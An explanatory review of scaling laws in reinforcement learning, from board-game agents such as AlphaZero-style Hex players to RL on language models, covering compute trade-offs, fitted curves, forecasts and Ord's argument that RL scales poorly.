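When Jones fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone, it predicted the results on the larger ones well, and the error shrank quickly with each board added to the fit.

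Doubling the compute adds 510 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 154 Elo points, which corresponds to a win rate of 71%. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and compares it to a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Agents may similarly collect strategies in proportion to their compute, with the better strategy winning, but Jones treats the resemblance as only suggestive.

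### Exchanging training for search

Jones trained the agents with searches of 64 positions per move, then tested some of them with searches of 1 to 512 positions to vary the compute used during play. An agent with ten times the training compute could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play.

Suppose a network needs 500,000 FLOP to evaluate a position, as one of Jones's did, and has had 10^15 FLOP of training. Searching 64 positions takes 3.2 × 10^7 FLOP per move. With 10^16 FLOP of training, the same network would play equally well after searching 64 / 15 ≈ 4 positions, which takes about 2 × 10^6 FLOP per move. The extra 9 × 10^15 FLOP of training saves 3 × 10^7 FLOP per move, so it reduces total compute only after about 300 million moves. For a single tournament, the larger search would use far less compute than the extra training.

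This trade-off has a limit, because an agent has to evaluate at least one position. In this example, a second tenfold increase in training compute would reach that limit before saving another factor of 15.

Jones had expected test-time compute to be much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones suggests this is because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position the agent might meet. The gains from search are also regular. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to one set of Jones's test-time results and accurately predicted the results of larger searches.

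### Connect Four, Pentago and Oware

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. They converted Elo ratings into a playing strength γ, using Elo = 400 × log₁₀(γ). An agent of strength γ₁ then has an expected score of γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂) against one of strength γ₂. If Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of a quantity such as compute, γ follows a power law in that quantity.

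In Connect Four, strength grew as N^0.88 when every network had ample training, where N is the number of parameters. It grew as C^0.55 when each level of compute had the best network size for it. Both laws hold along the line of best sizes, so

N^0.88 ∝ C^0.55, and therefore N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) ≈ C^0.62.

With ten times the compute, the network should be about 4.2 times as large. The exponents for Pentago were 0.87, 0.55 and 0.63, almost identical to those for Connect Four, although a player has up to 288 possible moves per turn in Pentago compared with 7 in Connect Four.

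An exponent of 0.55 means that ten times the compute adds 220 Elo points, less than half of what Jones found in Hex. Neumann and Gros couldn't explain the gap. It may come from differences between the games, or from Jones varying the depth of the networks as well as their width. The Elo gain from extra compute can evidently differ by more than a factor of two between fairly simple board games, even with nearly the same method.

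Scaling was less orderly in a third game, Oware, where the largest networks ended up weaker than medium-sized ones, even though a larger network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can. Neumann and Gros suspected that the input format was the cause, as it gave the number of seeds in each pit instead of a grid of zeros and ones. They had seen the same failure in a toy problem and fixed it with a rule from AlphaGo Zero that let a new network generate training games only if it beat the current one.

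They also compared their trend with DeepMind's programs and suggested that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero might have used networks up to 100 times too small for their compute. Comparing parameter counts is misleading here, because AlphaGo Zero's network applies most of its parameters at all 361 points of a Go board, while the networks in the experiment used each parameter once per position. If size means operations per evaluation, AlphaGo Zero's network was about 361 times larger than its parameter count suggests, which more than offsets the factor of 100.

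### Intrinsic performance

Single-player games have no opponent, so researchers usually report an agent's average score, which need not rise smoothly with skill. In the shooting game StarPilot, the agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that an agent needs some ability to aim and dodge before it can score 5 or 10, but little more to score 15 or 20. Its score can therefore rise sharply while its skill improves steadily.

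They solved the problem by converting each score into the compute needed to reach it. An agent's intrinsic performance is the minimum compute needed to train a network of any size to the same average score with the same method. If the most efficient network reaches an average of 10 points with 10^15 FLOP, then every agent that averages 10 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^15 FLOP, including an oversized network that took 3 × 10^15.

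For the most efficient agents, intrinsic performance equals training compute by definition, so plotting one against the other reveals nothing about the return on compute. The relationship that can be tested is

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E),

where I is intrinsic performance, N the number of parameters, E the number of steps the agent takes in the game, and the other symbols are constants. It has the same form as the law that Kaplan and colleagues found for language models. Since compute is proportional to N × E, the formula also implies that the best network size grows as

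N ∝ C^(1 / (1 + α_N/α_E)).

Hilton and colleagues tested this on three video games from the Procgen collection, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a task in which the agent earned rewards for labelling handwritten digits. The formula fitted well once they left out the start of training.

Two of the games had a measure of performance defined independently of compute, which makes them better evidence about the returns to compute. In CoinRun, an agent either collects a coin or fails. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the ratio of failures to successes by about 60% in easy mode and 67% in hard mode. In Dota 2, the agents' ratings followed the formula until they flattened at the top, perhaps because this family of networks was near its limit.

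The digit task let the team vary how far back the training method assigned credit for each reward. The number of steps an agent needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly linearly with this distance, because the method credited more actions unrelated to the reward when it looked further back. This may partly explain why a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the easiest version of the digit task before that size became the most efficient choice.

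### Whether small runs predict large ones

Fitting a curve to finished training runs is easier than predicting new ones. The most direct test of such predictions is in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a Google DeepMind paper by Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026). They trained agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, a game of exploring and fighting, and invented a kind of Elo rating for single-player games. Two agents play the same 1,024 levels separately, and the agent with the higher score on a level wins that level.

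The researchers fitted straight lines to the best ratings achieved with 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP of training compute, then trained agents with 10 and 100 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit.

| Rating | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted at 10^18 FLOP | 1,152 | 2,043 |
| Best measured at 10^18 FLOP | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| Predicted at 10^19 FLOP | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| Measured at 10^19 FLOP | 1,312 | 2,186 |

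At 10^19 FLOP, both agents scored about 80 points below what the fitted lines predicted. The lines predict those scores at a little under half that compute. Marin's forecast for a language model extrapolated further beyond its data but was off by only about 11% in compute.

The gain from the last tenfold increase fell further below the prediction. With the network sizes the fit recommended, it was 210 points in StarPilot and 123 in Craftax, compared with predictions of 241 and 224. One more data point can't show whether the Craftax line is bending, but the rating forecast was clearly better than the improvement forecast. Lines fitted to the average score gave even worse forecasts, and in Craftax the score didn't follow a straight line even within the fitted range.

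The Craftax run is nonetheless strong evidence that more compute helps. With a plain algorithm from 2016, it scored 54.0% on the benchmark, where the previous best was 20.6%. It used 135 billion frames of play, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the best network size doesn't always grow with compute. In Craftax, the larger of two networks did better at 10^14 FLOP, worse at 3 × 10^14 and better again at 10^15. They think the smaller network did better at 3 × 10^14 because the agents were replacing one skill with another. The agents had first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting as they learned to enter a dungeon for a larger reward. This change didn't need more capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more frames for the same compute.

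### Predicting how much practice an agent needs

Value-based methods, which estimate future reward as DQN did, can reuse stored experience, so a developer can spend compute on more updates per step of play. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied this choice in 12 tasks, mostly control of simulated bodies. If σ is the number of updates per step of experience, the amount of experience D needed to reach a chosen score is

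D = D_min + (b / σ)^a,

where D_min, a and b are constants for the task. More updates reduce the experience needed, but never below D_min. The compute is

10 × N × B × σ × D,

where B is the number of samples in each update. The factor is 10, not the 6 used for language models, because each update takes extra forward passes. As D approaches its minimum, further updates mostly add compute.

Fits to small budgets correctly predicted how best to divide two larger budgets between compute and experience. Rybkin and colleagues kept the network size fixed, but *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) varied it, using networks 256 to 4,096 neurons wide. Its predictions of D were off by 10% on average for the settings used in the fit and by 18% for settings outside that range. For the same compute, increasing only the number of updates required 26% more experience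 than the best mix of updates and network size, and enlarging only the network required 11% more.

These errors are small enough for the predictions to be useful in planning. But both studies predict the resources needed to reach a score that the researchers choose in advance, so they don't show how far the score would rise with ten times the compute.

### Why larger networks used to fail

Until recently, most networks for controlling simulated bodies had only two to five layers, because larger ones often learned less. One cause is that the targets keep moving. In supervised learning, the right answer for an example stays the same. In value-based RL, the target for an action is

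reward + γ × estimated value of the next action,

where γ is slightly below 1 and the estimate comes from the network itself or a recent copy. Every update therefore changes the answers that later updates aim for, and errors can feed on themselves.

*Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of moving targets without any RL, by training image classifiers of several depths. Shallow and deep networks both learned well with fixed labels. When the researchers shuffled the labels from time to time, the shallow networks partly recovered and the deep ones collapsed. The gradients, which determine how much each parameter changes, had become too small in the deep networks. Deep networks also collapsed on Atari games, where many of their neurons stopped responding to the input.

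Researchers call this declining ability to learn a loss of plasticity. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives it mathematically from moving targets and changing data. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to three control tasks and found that in the hardest settings, unstable value estimates did more damage than gradual loss of plasticity.

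Fu and colleagues found a different problem with small networks by training a second network only to copy the main network's targets. When the main network was small, even a large copier predicted these targets poorly on experience it hadn't seen, because the targets themselves were poor. Larger main networks produced better targets. The team's networks already had design features that keep training stable, which is probably why extra size helped.

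An agent can also run short of useful data, since it learns only from what it has tried. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) separated exploration from learning capacity by having one network control the simulated body while a deep and a shallow network learned only from its recorded experience. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the controlling network was deep and explored widely, but both learners did badly when the controlling network was shallow. A large network therefore needs varied experience, and collecting that experience requires a capable agent.

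### What made larger networks help

Most of the remedies keep the learning signal steady. The methods reviewed in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) include taking targets from a slowly updated copy of the network and resetting neurons that have stopped responding. Creus Castanyer and colleagues added connections that carry the processed image directly to every later layer, and an optimiser that accounts for the curvature of the loss. Together these changes improved results in 90% of 57 Atari games, with a median gain of 83%.

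Wang and colleagues changed the learning problem as well. Their agents learn to tell whether a state and a goal come from the same stretch of experience, which turns RL into a kind of classification. With this method, shortcut connections between layers and a fast simulator, they increased depth from 4 layers to as many as 1,024. Increasing depth to up to 64 layers raised performance 2 to 5 times on robot-arm tasks and more than 50 times on some tasks with a simulated human body. Depth also added capacity with fewer parameters than width did. A network 8 layers deep and 256 neurons wide beat one 4 layers deep and 2,048 wide, which had roughly 30 times as many parameters in those layers.

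Performance often jumped as the networks got deeper. With 4 layers, the simulated human fell or threw itself towards the goal. With 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to get over a wall in a maze. The score measures time spent near the goal, so it can stay low until an agent learns to reach it, much as all-or-nothing marking hides gradual progress in language models. But the agents also behaved quite differently at different depths, so the scoring can't fully explain the jumps.

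Standard value-based methods did not improve with the extra depth in these tests, and deeper networks helped little on fixed datasets. The Atari results show that a value-based agent can benefit from a deeper network after changes to its design, so the limit probably comes from particular combinations of method and network. Extra compute helped little in these tasks until researchers found a combination that worked, so compute alone doesn't explain the gains.

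### Comparison with language models

The best network size grows with compute at broadly similar rates in RL and language modelling:

| Study | Task | Exponent | Size increase for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four and Pentago | 0.62–0.63 | about 4× |
| Neumann and Gros | Oware | 0.49 | about 3× |
| Hilton and colleagues | Procgen games | 0.40–0.65 | 2.5–4.5× |
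| Hilton and colleagues | Dota 2, one-on-one | 0.76 | about 6× |
| Hilton and colleagues | Labelling digits | 0.66–0.80 | 4.6–6.3× |
| Zheng and colleagues | StarPilot and Craftax | 0.43–0.44 | about 3× |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Language | 0.73 | about 5× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Language | 0.50 | about 3× |

Hilton and colleagues mention a conjecture that careful measurement would give an exponent of about 0.5 for the growth of the best model size with compute in every domain. They used a single training run for many compute budgets, the same shortcut that seems to have raised the estimate by Kaplan and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues trained separate agents for each budget and got values close to 0.5, which supports the conjecture a little, though they measured network size in operations per frame. The best size at a given budget varies much more between domains than the exponent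 does. Hilton and colleagues found that the best size was smaller in RL than in language or image modelling, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, except in the digit task.

Scaling laws are more dependable for language models than for reinforcement learning (RL). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), those for language models have held over six orders of magnitude in model size. In RL, regular trends appear only when researchers choose a suitable measure, which isn't always the obvious one. Neumann and Gros found that their networks' loss on Connect Four positions was a poor guide to playing strength, even though strength followed a power law. In language models, by contrast, loss usually scales more regularly than scores on particular tasks.

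The experiments also used far less compute than the largest game-playing systems. Jones's biggest runs used about 10^17 FLOP, and Zheng and colleagues' biggest used 10^19. Judging by network width and the number of steps, Hilton and colleagues' Dota 2 runs used less than 10^20. AlphaStar used at least 1,000 times more. It also trained against a league of opponents and learned from human games, and none of these experiments did either.

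AlphaGo Zero offers only a weak check on the board-game laws at that scale. Its long run used twelve times as much compute as its short run, which should have added about 550 Elo points at the rate Jones found in Hex, or 240 at the rate in Connect Four. The actual gain was probably at most 850 points, but that limit is too high to show which rate fits better.

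## Reinforcement learning on language models

The agents that learned Hex or StarPilot began by moving at random, but a language model begins reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining on trillions of tokens. It can already write plausible solutions to many problems, and some of them are right. RL makes the right ones more common. RL gave developers a second large use for training compute, and from late 2024 they increased RL compute much faster than pretraining compute.

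### How a model learns to reason

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical version of the training loop. The model receives a maths problem and writes 16 answers, which differ because it draws every token at random according to its own probabilities. Each answer has up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning, followed by a short solution. A program then compares each final result with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

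The next step turns rewards into advantages, which measure how much better an answer did than the average of its group. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is (4 − 12) / 16 = −0.5, so

advantage of a right answer = 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5
advantage of a wrong answer = −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5.

The update makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The updated model then answers the next batch of problems. The program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning, so a habit such as double-checking a sum becomes more common only if answers that contain it are right more often.

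If all 16 answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A group of 16 contains at least one right answer only 1.6% of the time if the model solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, but 99% of the time if it solves it once in four. This kind of RL therefore needs problems of suitable difficulty and a model that is already fairly good, which is probably one reason it didn't work well earlier.

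Most of the chips in a reinforcement learning run generate answers. In a standard run with 80 GPUs, 64 generated answers and 16 calculated updates to the model. The GPUs generating answers don't wait for each update to finish, so part of an answer may come from an older version of the model. To correct for this, the update weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the version that generated it, up to a cap.

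### Why RL compute could grow so fast

Until OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). With the new post-training methods, tripling post-training compute improved models at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. At a ratio of 100 to 1, tripling post-training compute adds only 2% to the total, while tripling pretraining compute nearly triples it.

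Pretraining also looked less attractive at the time. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, recounts how OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, disappointed many people and seemed to support reports of falling returns to pretraining. RL also eased the shortage of new text, since the model generates its own training data.

This kind of post-training compute could not grow so fast for long and remain a small part of the training budget. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, starting from 1% of pretraining compute in September 2024, it would match pretraining compute by May 2025. Each tenfold increase after that would greatly increase the whole budget.

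### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI published two charts with o1 that plot the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, one against the compute used for RL and the other against test-time compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), worked out from the spacing that each axis covers a factor of about 100 in compute. Over that range, the score rose from about 33% to 66% with more RL and from about 20% to 80% with more test-time compute.

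OpenAI later showed a chart covering a wider range of RL compute for o1 and its successor o3, on another version of AIME. The score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. Both charts imply a gain of about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. But they cover only one competition, and OpenAI hasn't said what it counted as RL compute or whether it changed the method between the two models.

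How much of the total went to RL is known reliably for only one of the well-known early models, DeepSeek's R1-Zero:

| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | about 1% | Ord's illustration |
| R1-Zero | 3.75% | reported GPU-hours |
| o3 | about 10% | Ord's illustration, from a tenfold increase over o1 |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | Ord's reading of a chart from xAI |

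The Grok 4 chart may compare chip time, and chips probably do fewer operations per hour in RL than in pretraining. If the two stages took equal chip time, RL would account for about a third of the operations rather than half, at the midpoints of the utilisation ranges Denain and Wu assumed. Even so, if Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP covers both stages, xAI used thousands of times as much compute for RL as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, whose paper came out six months earlier.

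The disclosures of 2026 are less specific. In April, Meta reported that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Compute can grow faster than the number of steps, because answers often get longer during training. Curves fitted to Cheng and colleagues' experiments imply that compute grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 1.4, so doubling the steps took about 2.6 times the compute. OpenAI credited its GPT-6 Astra model to work on pretraining, RL and alignment, according to The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, but there seems to be no public figure for how it divided the compute among them.

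### An experiment with 400,000 GPU-hours

Since the companies reveal so little, the best evidence on the returns to RL compute comes from controlled experiments. Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They set aside 1,000 problems from the same collection and measured the share of the model's answers to them that were correct after every 100 updates.

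The team first varied one design choice at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. It combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid them one by one in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero used, but on newer, faster chips.

In each stable run, the share of right answers R followed an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

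Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve.

| Version of ScaleRL | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Answers up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Batch size 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
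| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

After 8,000 GPU-hours, the standard version had made

1 / (1 + (2,542 / 8,000)^1.92) ≈ 90%

of its possible gain, and after 16,000 it had made 97%. Pretraining follows a very different pattern. On the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, so there is always a good deal left to gain. Here ten times the compute eventually removes about 99% of the gap to the ceiling. The ceiling itself is well below a perfect score, so a developer soon has to change the recipe, the problems or the model to get more out of extra compute.

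Longer answers, a larger batch and a larger model each raised the performance ceiling by more than 0.02, the margin of error the team estimated from three repeated runs. The larger model also outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute, which suggests that pretraining compute helps determine what RL can achieve.

Two technical choices also raised the ceiling. One was the loss function, in particular how it limits the weight of tokens written by an older version of the model. The other was more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The program that writes answers and the one that calculates updates give slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the extra precision reduced this mismatch.

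Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers, how to rescale the advantages and whether to penalise long answers, mainly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. The division isn't clean, however, because a choice can raise the ceiling of a fragile recipe but affect only the speed of a robust one. When the team started from the finished recipe and reversed one choice in each run, the ceiling hardly moved, even without the more precise arithmetic.

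Short tests can also favour the wrong recipe. On the fitted curves, the small-batch version has made 79% of its possible gain after 5,000 GPU-hours and the large-batch version only 21%, yet the large-batch version ends up higher. Some recipes never reach a plateau. In the team's version of DeepSeek's recipe, training became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers hit the length limit.

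Khatri and colleagues tested whether the curve could predict results by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run. The results over the next 50,000 closely followed the prediction. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Because the learning rate was constant, the results partway through a run were a fair guide to those of a shorter run. This wasn't true in the language-model experiments of Kaplan and colleagues.

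This test is much easier than it sounds because it used the first half of a run to predict the second half. The largest extrapolation was therefore less than threefold, compared with 300-fold for Marin's language model. By 50,000 GPU-hours, the fitted curve had already covered 93% of the possible gain, and it predicted a further rise of at most 3 percentage points. The result is good evidence that the curve flattens where the fit predicts, but it can't show how a different recipe would perform with ten times the compute.

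The estimated ceiling also depended on the choice of formula. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, although the run was levelling off near 0.65.

### A straight line or an S-curve

Many developers stop RL long before a plateau appears, and over a limited range a simpler formula fits about as well:

R = R₀ + b × ln(C / C_ref).

Under the log-linear law, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score.

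Cheng and colleagues compared both laws on Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model. They trained one copy on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute.

The coefficients for the second copy on AIME 2024 make a good worked example. The model scored 14.3% before RL. With C in GPU-hours, the fitted curves are

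S-curve: 14.3 + 32.3 / (1 + (830 / C)^1.56)
straight line: 14.3 + 9.52 × ln(C / 160).

| GPU-hours | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22.1% | 23.0% |
| 800 | 30.0% | 29.6% |
| 1,600 | 38.1% | 36.2% |
| 3,200 | 43.1% | 42.8% |
| 5,000 | 44.8% | 47.1% |
| 10,000 | 45.9% | 53.7% |
| 50,000 | 46.5% | 69.0% |
| 500,000 | 46.6% | 90.9% |

The fitting data end at about 5,000 GPU-hours, judging by the coefficients. Up to that point, the curves never differ by more than about 2 points, and each explains about 98% of the variation in the scores. At twice that compute they differ by 8 points, and at ten times that compute they differ by 22. Beyond about 1.3 million GPU-hours, the straight line predicts scores above 100%, which are impossible.

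The later results for this copy followed the S-curve more closely, while those for the copy trained only on maths were closer to the straight line. Cheng and colleagues showed mathematically that if RL works by making useful reasoning strategies more likely, both can be good approximations over a short range, but the upper bound on the error grows with the square of the range. A good fit to early data is therefore not a good reason to trust either curve far beyond that data.

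At nearly twice the compute, both laws gave reliable forecasts for mathematics and for the average over several tests, but were less accurate for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had tested their forecasts on problems like those in training, where results are easier to predict. The fitted ceilings are also not very informative when performance on a test is far from its plateau. For the maths-only copy, the S-curve has a ceiling of 100% on a coding benchmark, but gets halfway there only after more than a million GPU-hours.

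More RL compute can also make a model worse at tasks it isn't being trained on. After 200 steps of maths training, Qwen's score for following instructions fell from 66.2% to 59.6%, and its score for using software tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7%.

### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

Ord used the OpenAI charts to argue that RL is an inefficient way to turn compute into ability. Raising an AIME score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times the test-time compute. The RL line is half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the RL compute. By the same rule, using ten times the RL compute raises scores about as much as letting the model do three times as much reasoning per question. Two other comparisons are consistent with this. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match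 it. On two other benchmarks, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its scores.

Ord thinks these gains were cheap while RL was a small part of training. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increased the total cost of training by about 9%, whereas making every answer three times as long would have tripled the cost of serving users. The gains stop being cheap when RL compute equals pretraining compute, as it seems to have done with Grok 4. Another tenfold increase in RL compute then multiplies the total training cost by (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5. In October 2025, Ord expected cheap RL scaling to end after perhaps one more tenfold increase.

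Ord also compares RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the pretraining compute. Citing Jones's board-game study and an Epoch AI estimate, Ord equates this with 1,000 times the test-time compute and therefore with 1,000,000 times the RL compute. Jones found a lower exchange rate in Hex, where ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the search compute. At that rate, 100 times the training compute would replace about 225 times the search compute, which Ord's rule converts to about 50,000 times the RL compute. That would still be far too expensive, but it shows how heavily Ord's estimate depends on a rough exchange rate.

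Jones's agents also learned by RL, but for them ten times as much training was equivalent to 15 times as much search, rather than three times. RL therefore doesn't always scale poorly. The difference is probably because AlphaZero-style training gives the network a better move to learn from in every position, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single pass-or-fail grade. Ord estimates that language models get less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation from RL as from pretraining.

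Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but considers the evidence for the factor of 10,000 thin, because it comes from a few points on charts without numbers. The slope also depends on the method. In one comparison by Khatri and colleagues, the score rose more than twice as steeply with ScaleRL as with DeepSeek's method. If a better method doubled the slope of OpenAI's line, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when it was a small part of the total, and has probably found better methods since.

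Multiplying Cheng and colleagues' log-linear slopes for AIME 2024 by ln 10 gives a gain of 13 points per tenfold increase in compute for the copy trained only on maths and 22 for the copy also trained on coding problems. The 16 points for OpenAI's much larger models fall between the two, so Ord's reading of the charts is plausible. But adding 5,000 coding problems raised the slope by about two-thirds, so the slope can't be a fixed property of RL.

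Ord's exchange rate also helps determine when more RL is worth buying. Let T be the cost of training a model whose RL and pretraining compute are equal, and D the cost of serving it to users. Increasing RL tenfold adds 4.5T to the training cost, while getting the same improvement from three times as much reasoning adds 2D to the serving cost. More RL is therefore cheaper if D is more than 2.25T. Serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and final training runs took about a tenth of its research spending the year before, so D may be around 10T. On those figures, one more tenfold increase in RL would cost much less than the extra reasoning, but a second would add 45T to save 20T. This agrees quite well with Ord's forecast, as long as methods don't improve.

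Serving users is becoming more efficient, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. At Epoch's estimated rate, the cost of a task that needs 30 times as much reasoning would fall to that of the original task in about one and a half to two years. The high cost applies mainly to the newest abilities, where Ord's argument is strongest.

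Through 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index kept rising about as fast as it had since the first reasoning models. That is evidence against a general stall, but it doesn't show how well RL scales, because longer reasoning, better methods and larger pretrained models also raise scores.

### Training or longer reasoning

Ord attributes most of the improvement from the first reasoning models to longer reasoning. RL raised their scores somewhat even when reasoning length stayed the same. It also enabled them to use reasoning about 30 times as long effectively, which produced a much larger gain.

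The effects of reinforcement learning and of longer reasoning are hard to separate because each depends on the other. A model without the training gains less from extra tokens, and a trained model that must answer immediately can't use much of what it has learned. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, allowing longer answers during training raised the performance ceiling but more than quadrupled the compute needed to get halfway to it. Longer reasoning therefore took more compute in training as well as at test time.

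Repeated attempts give another way to compare the two. Cheng and colleagues let Qwen answer each problem up to 1,024 times, before and after maths RL, and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right:

| Test | Before RL, 1 try | Before RL, 4 tries | After RL, 1 try | Before RL, 1,024 tries | After RL, 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 86.2% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
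| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 32.3% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 22.8% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 69.1% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 32.3% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

On four of the six tests, one try after RL did about as well as four tries before it. On the other two it matched fewer than four, though repeated guessing helps a lot on GPQA-Diamond because its questions are multiple-choice. Four tries also help only if somebody can tell which answer is right. A single try after RL doesn't require that, so RL is more useful in practice than the table suggests.

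With 1,024 tries, the model without RL training did slightly better on three tests. This fits the view that RL mostly makes a model more likely to use methods it already has. The two differences on AIME are weak evidence, since each comes from two problems out of 30, and three of those four problems were solved in only one to three of the 1,024 tries.

The BoxNet results are harder to explain as only a change in frequency. On one of its planning problems, Google's Gemma 3 model failed all 1,024 times before RL and succeeded 749 times afterwards. Its success rate beforehand was very probably below 0.3%, so no practical number of repeated attempts would have replaced the training. Losses of the same kind also occur. Qwen solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts before RL, but after RL on maths and coding it failed every time because the programs it wrote were too slow.

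Epoch AI likewise thinks RL lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of test-time compute, but that the models often need long reasoning to do them. Newer models don't always take longer, however. The Tribune reports that GPT-6 Astra finished a set of computer tasks in 47% less time than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Faster chips or fewer delays could explain some of the difference, so it is only a rough sign that training has replaced some reasoning.

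### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, and was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search, yet it very probably used less training compute. Epoch AI attributes this to new returns to post-training, estimating that reasoning methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. For example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of ordinary post-training. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten rough because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

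Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute mainly because it lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, which would have produced something better still. RL on a larger model needs more compute for every answer and trial run, and it needs good problems that people have to design and collect. OpenAI was under pressure to release a model soon, because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered. OpenAI has not confirmed this account.

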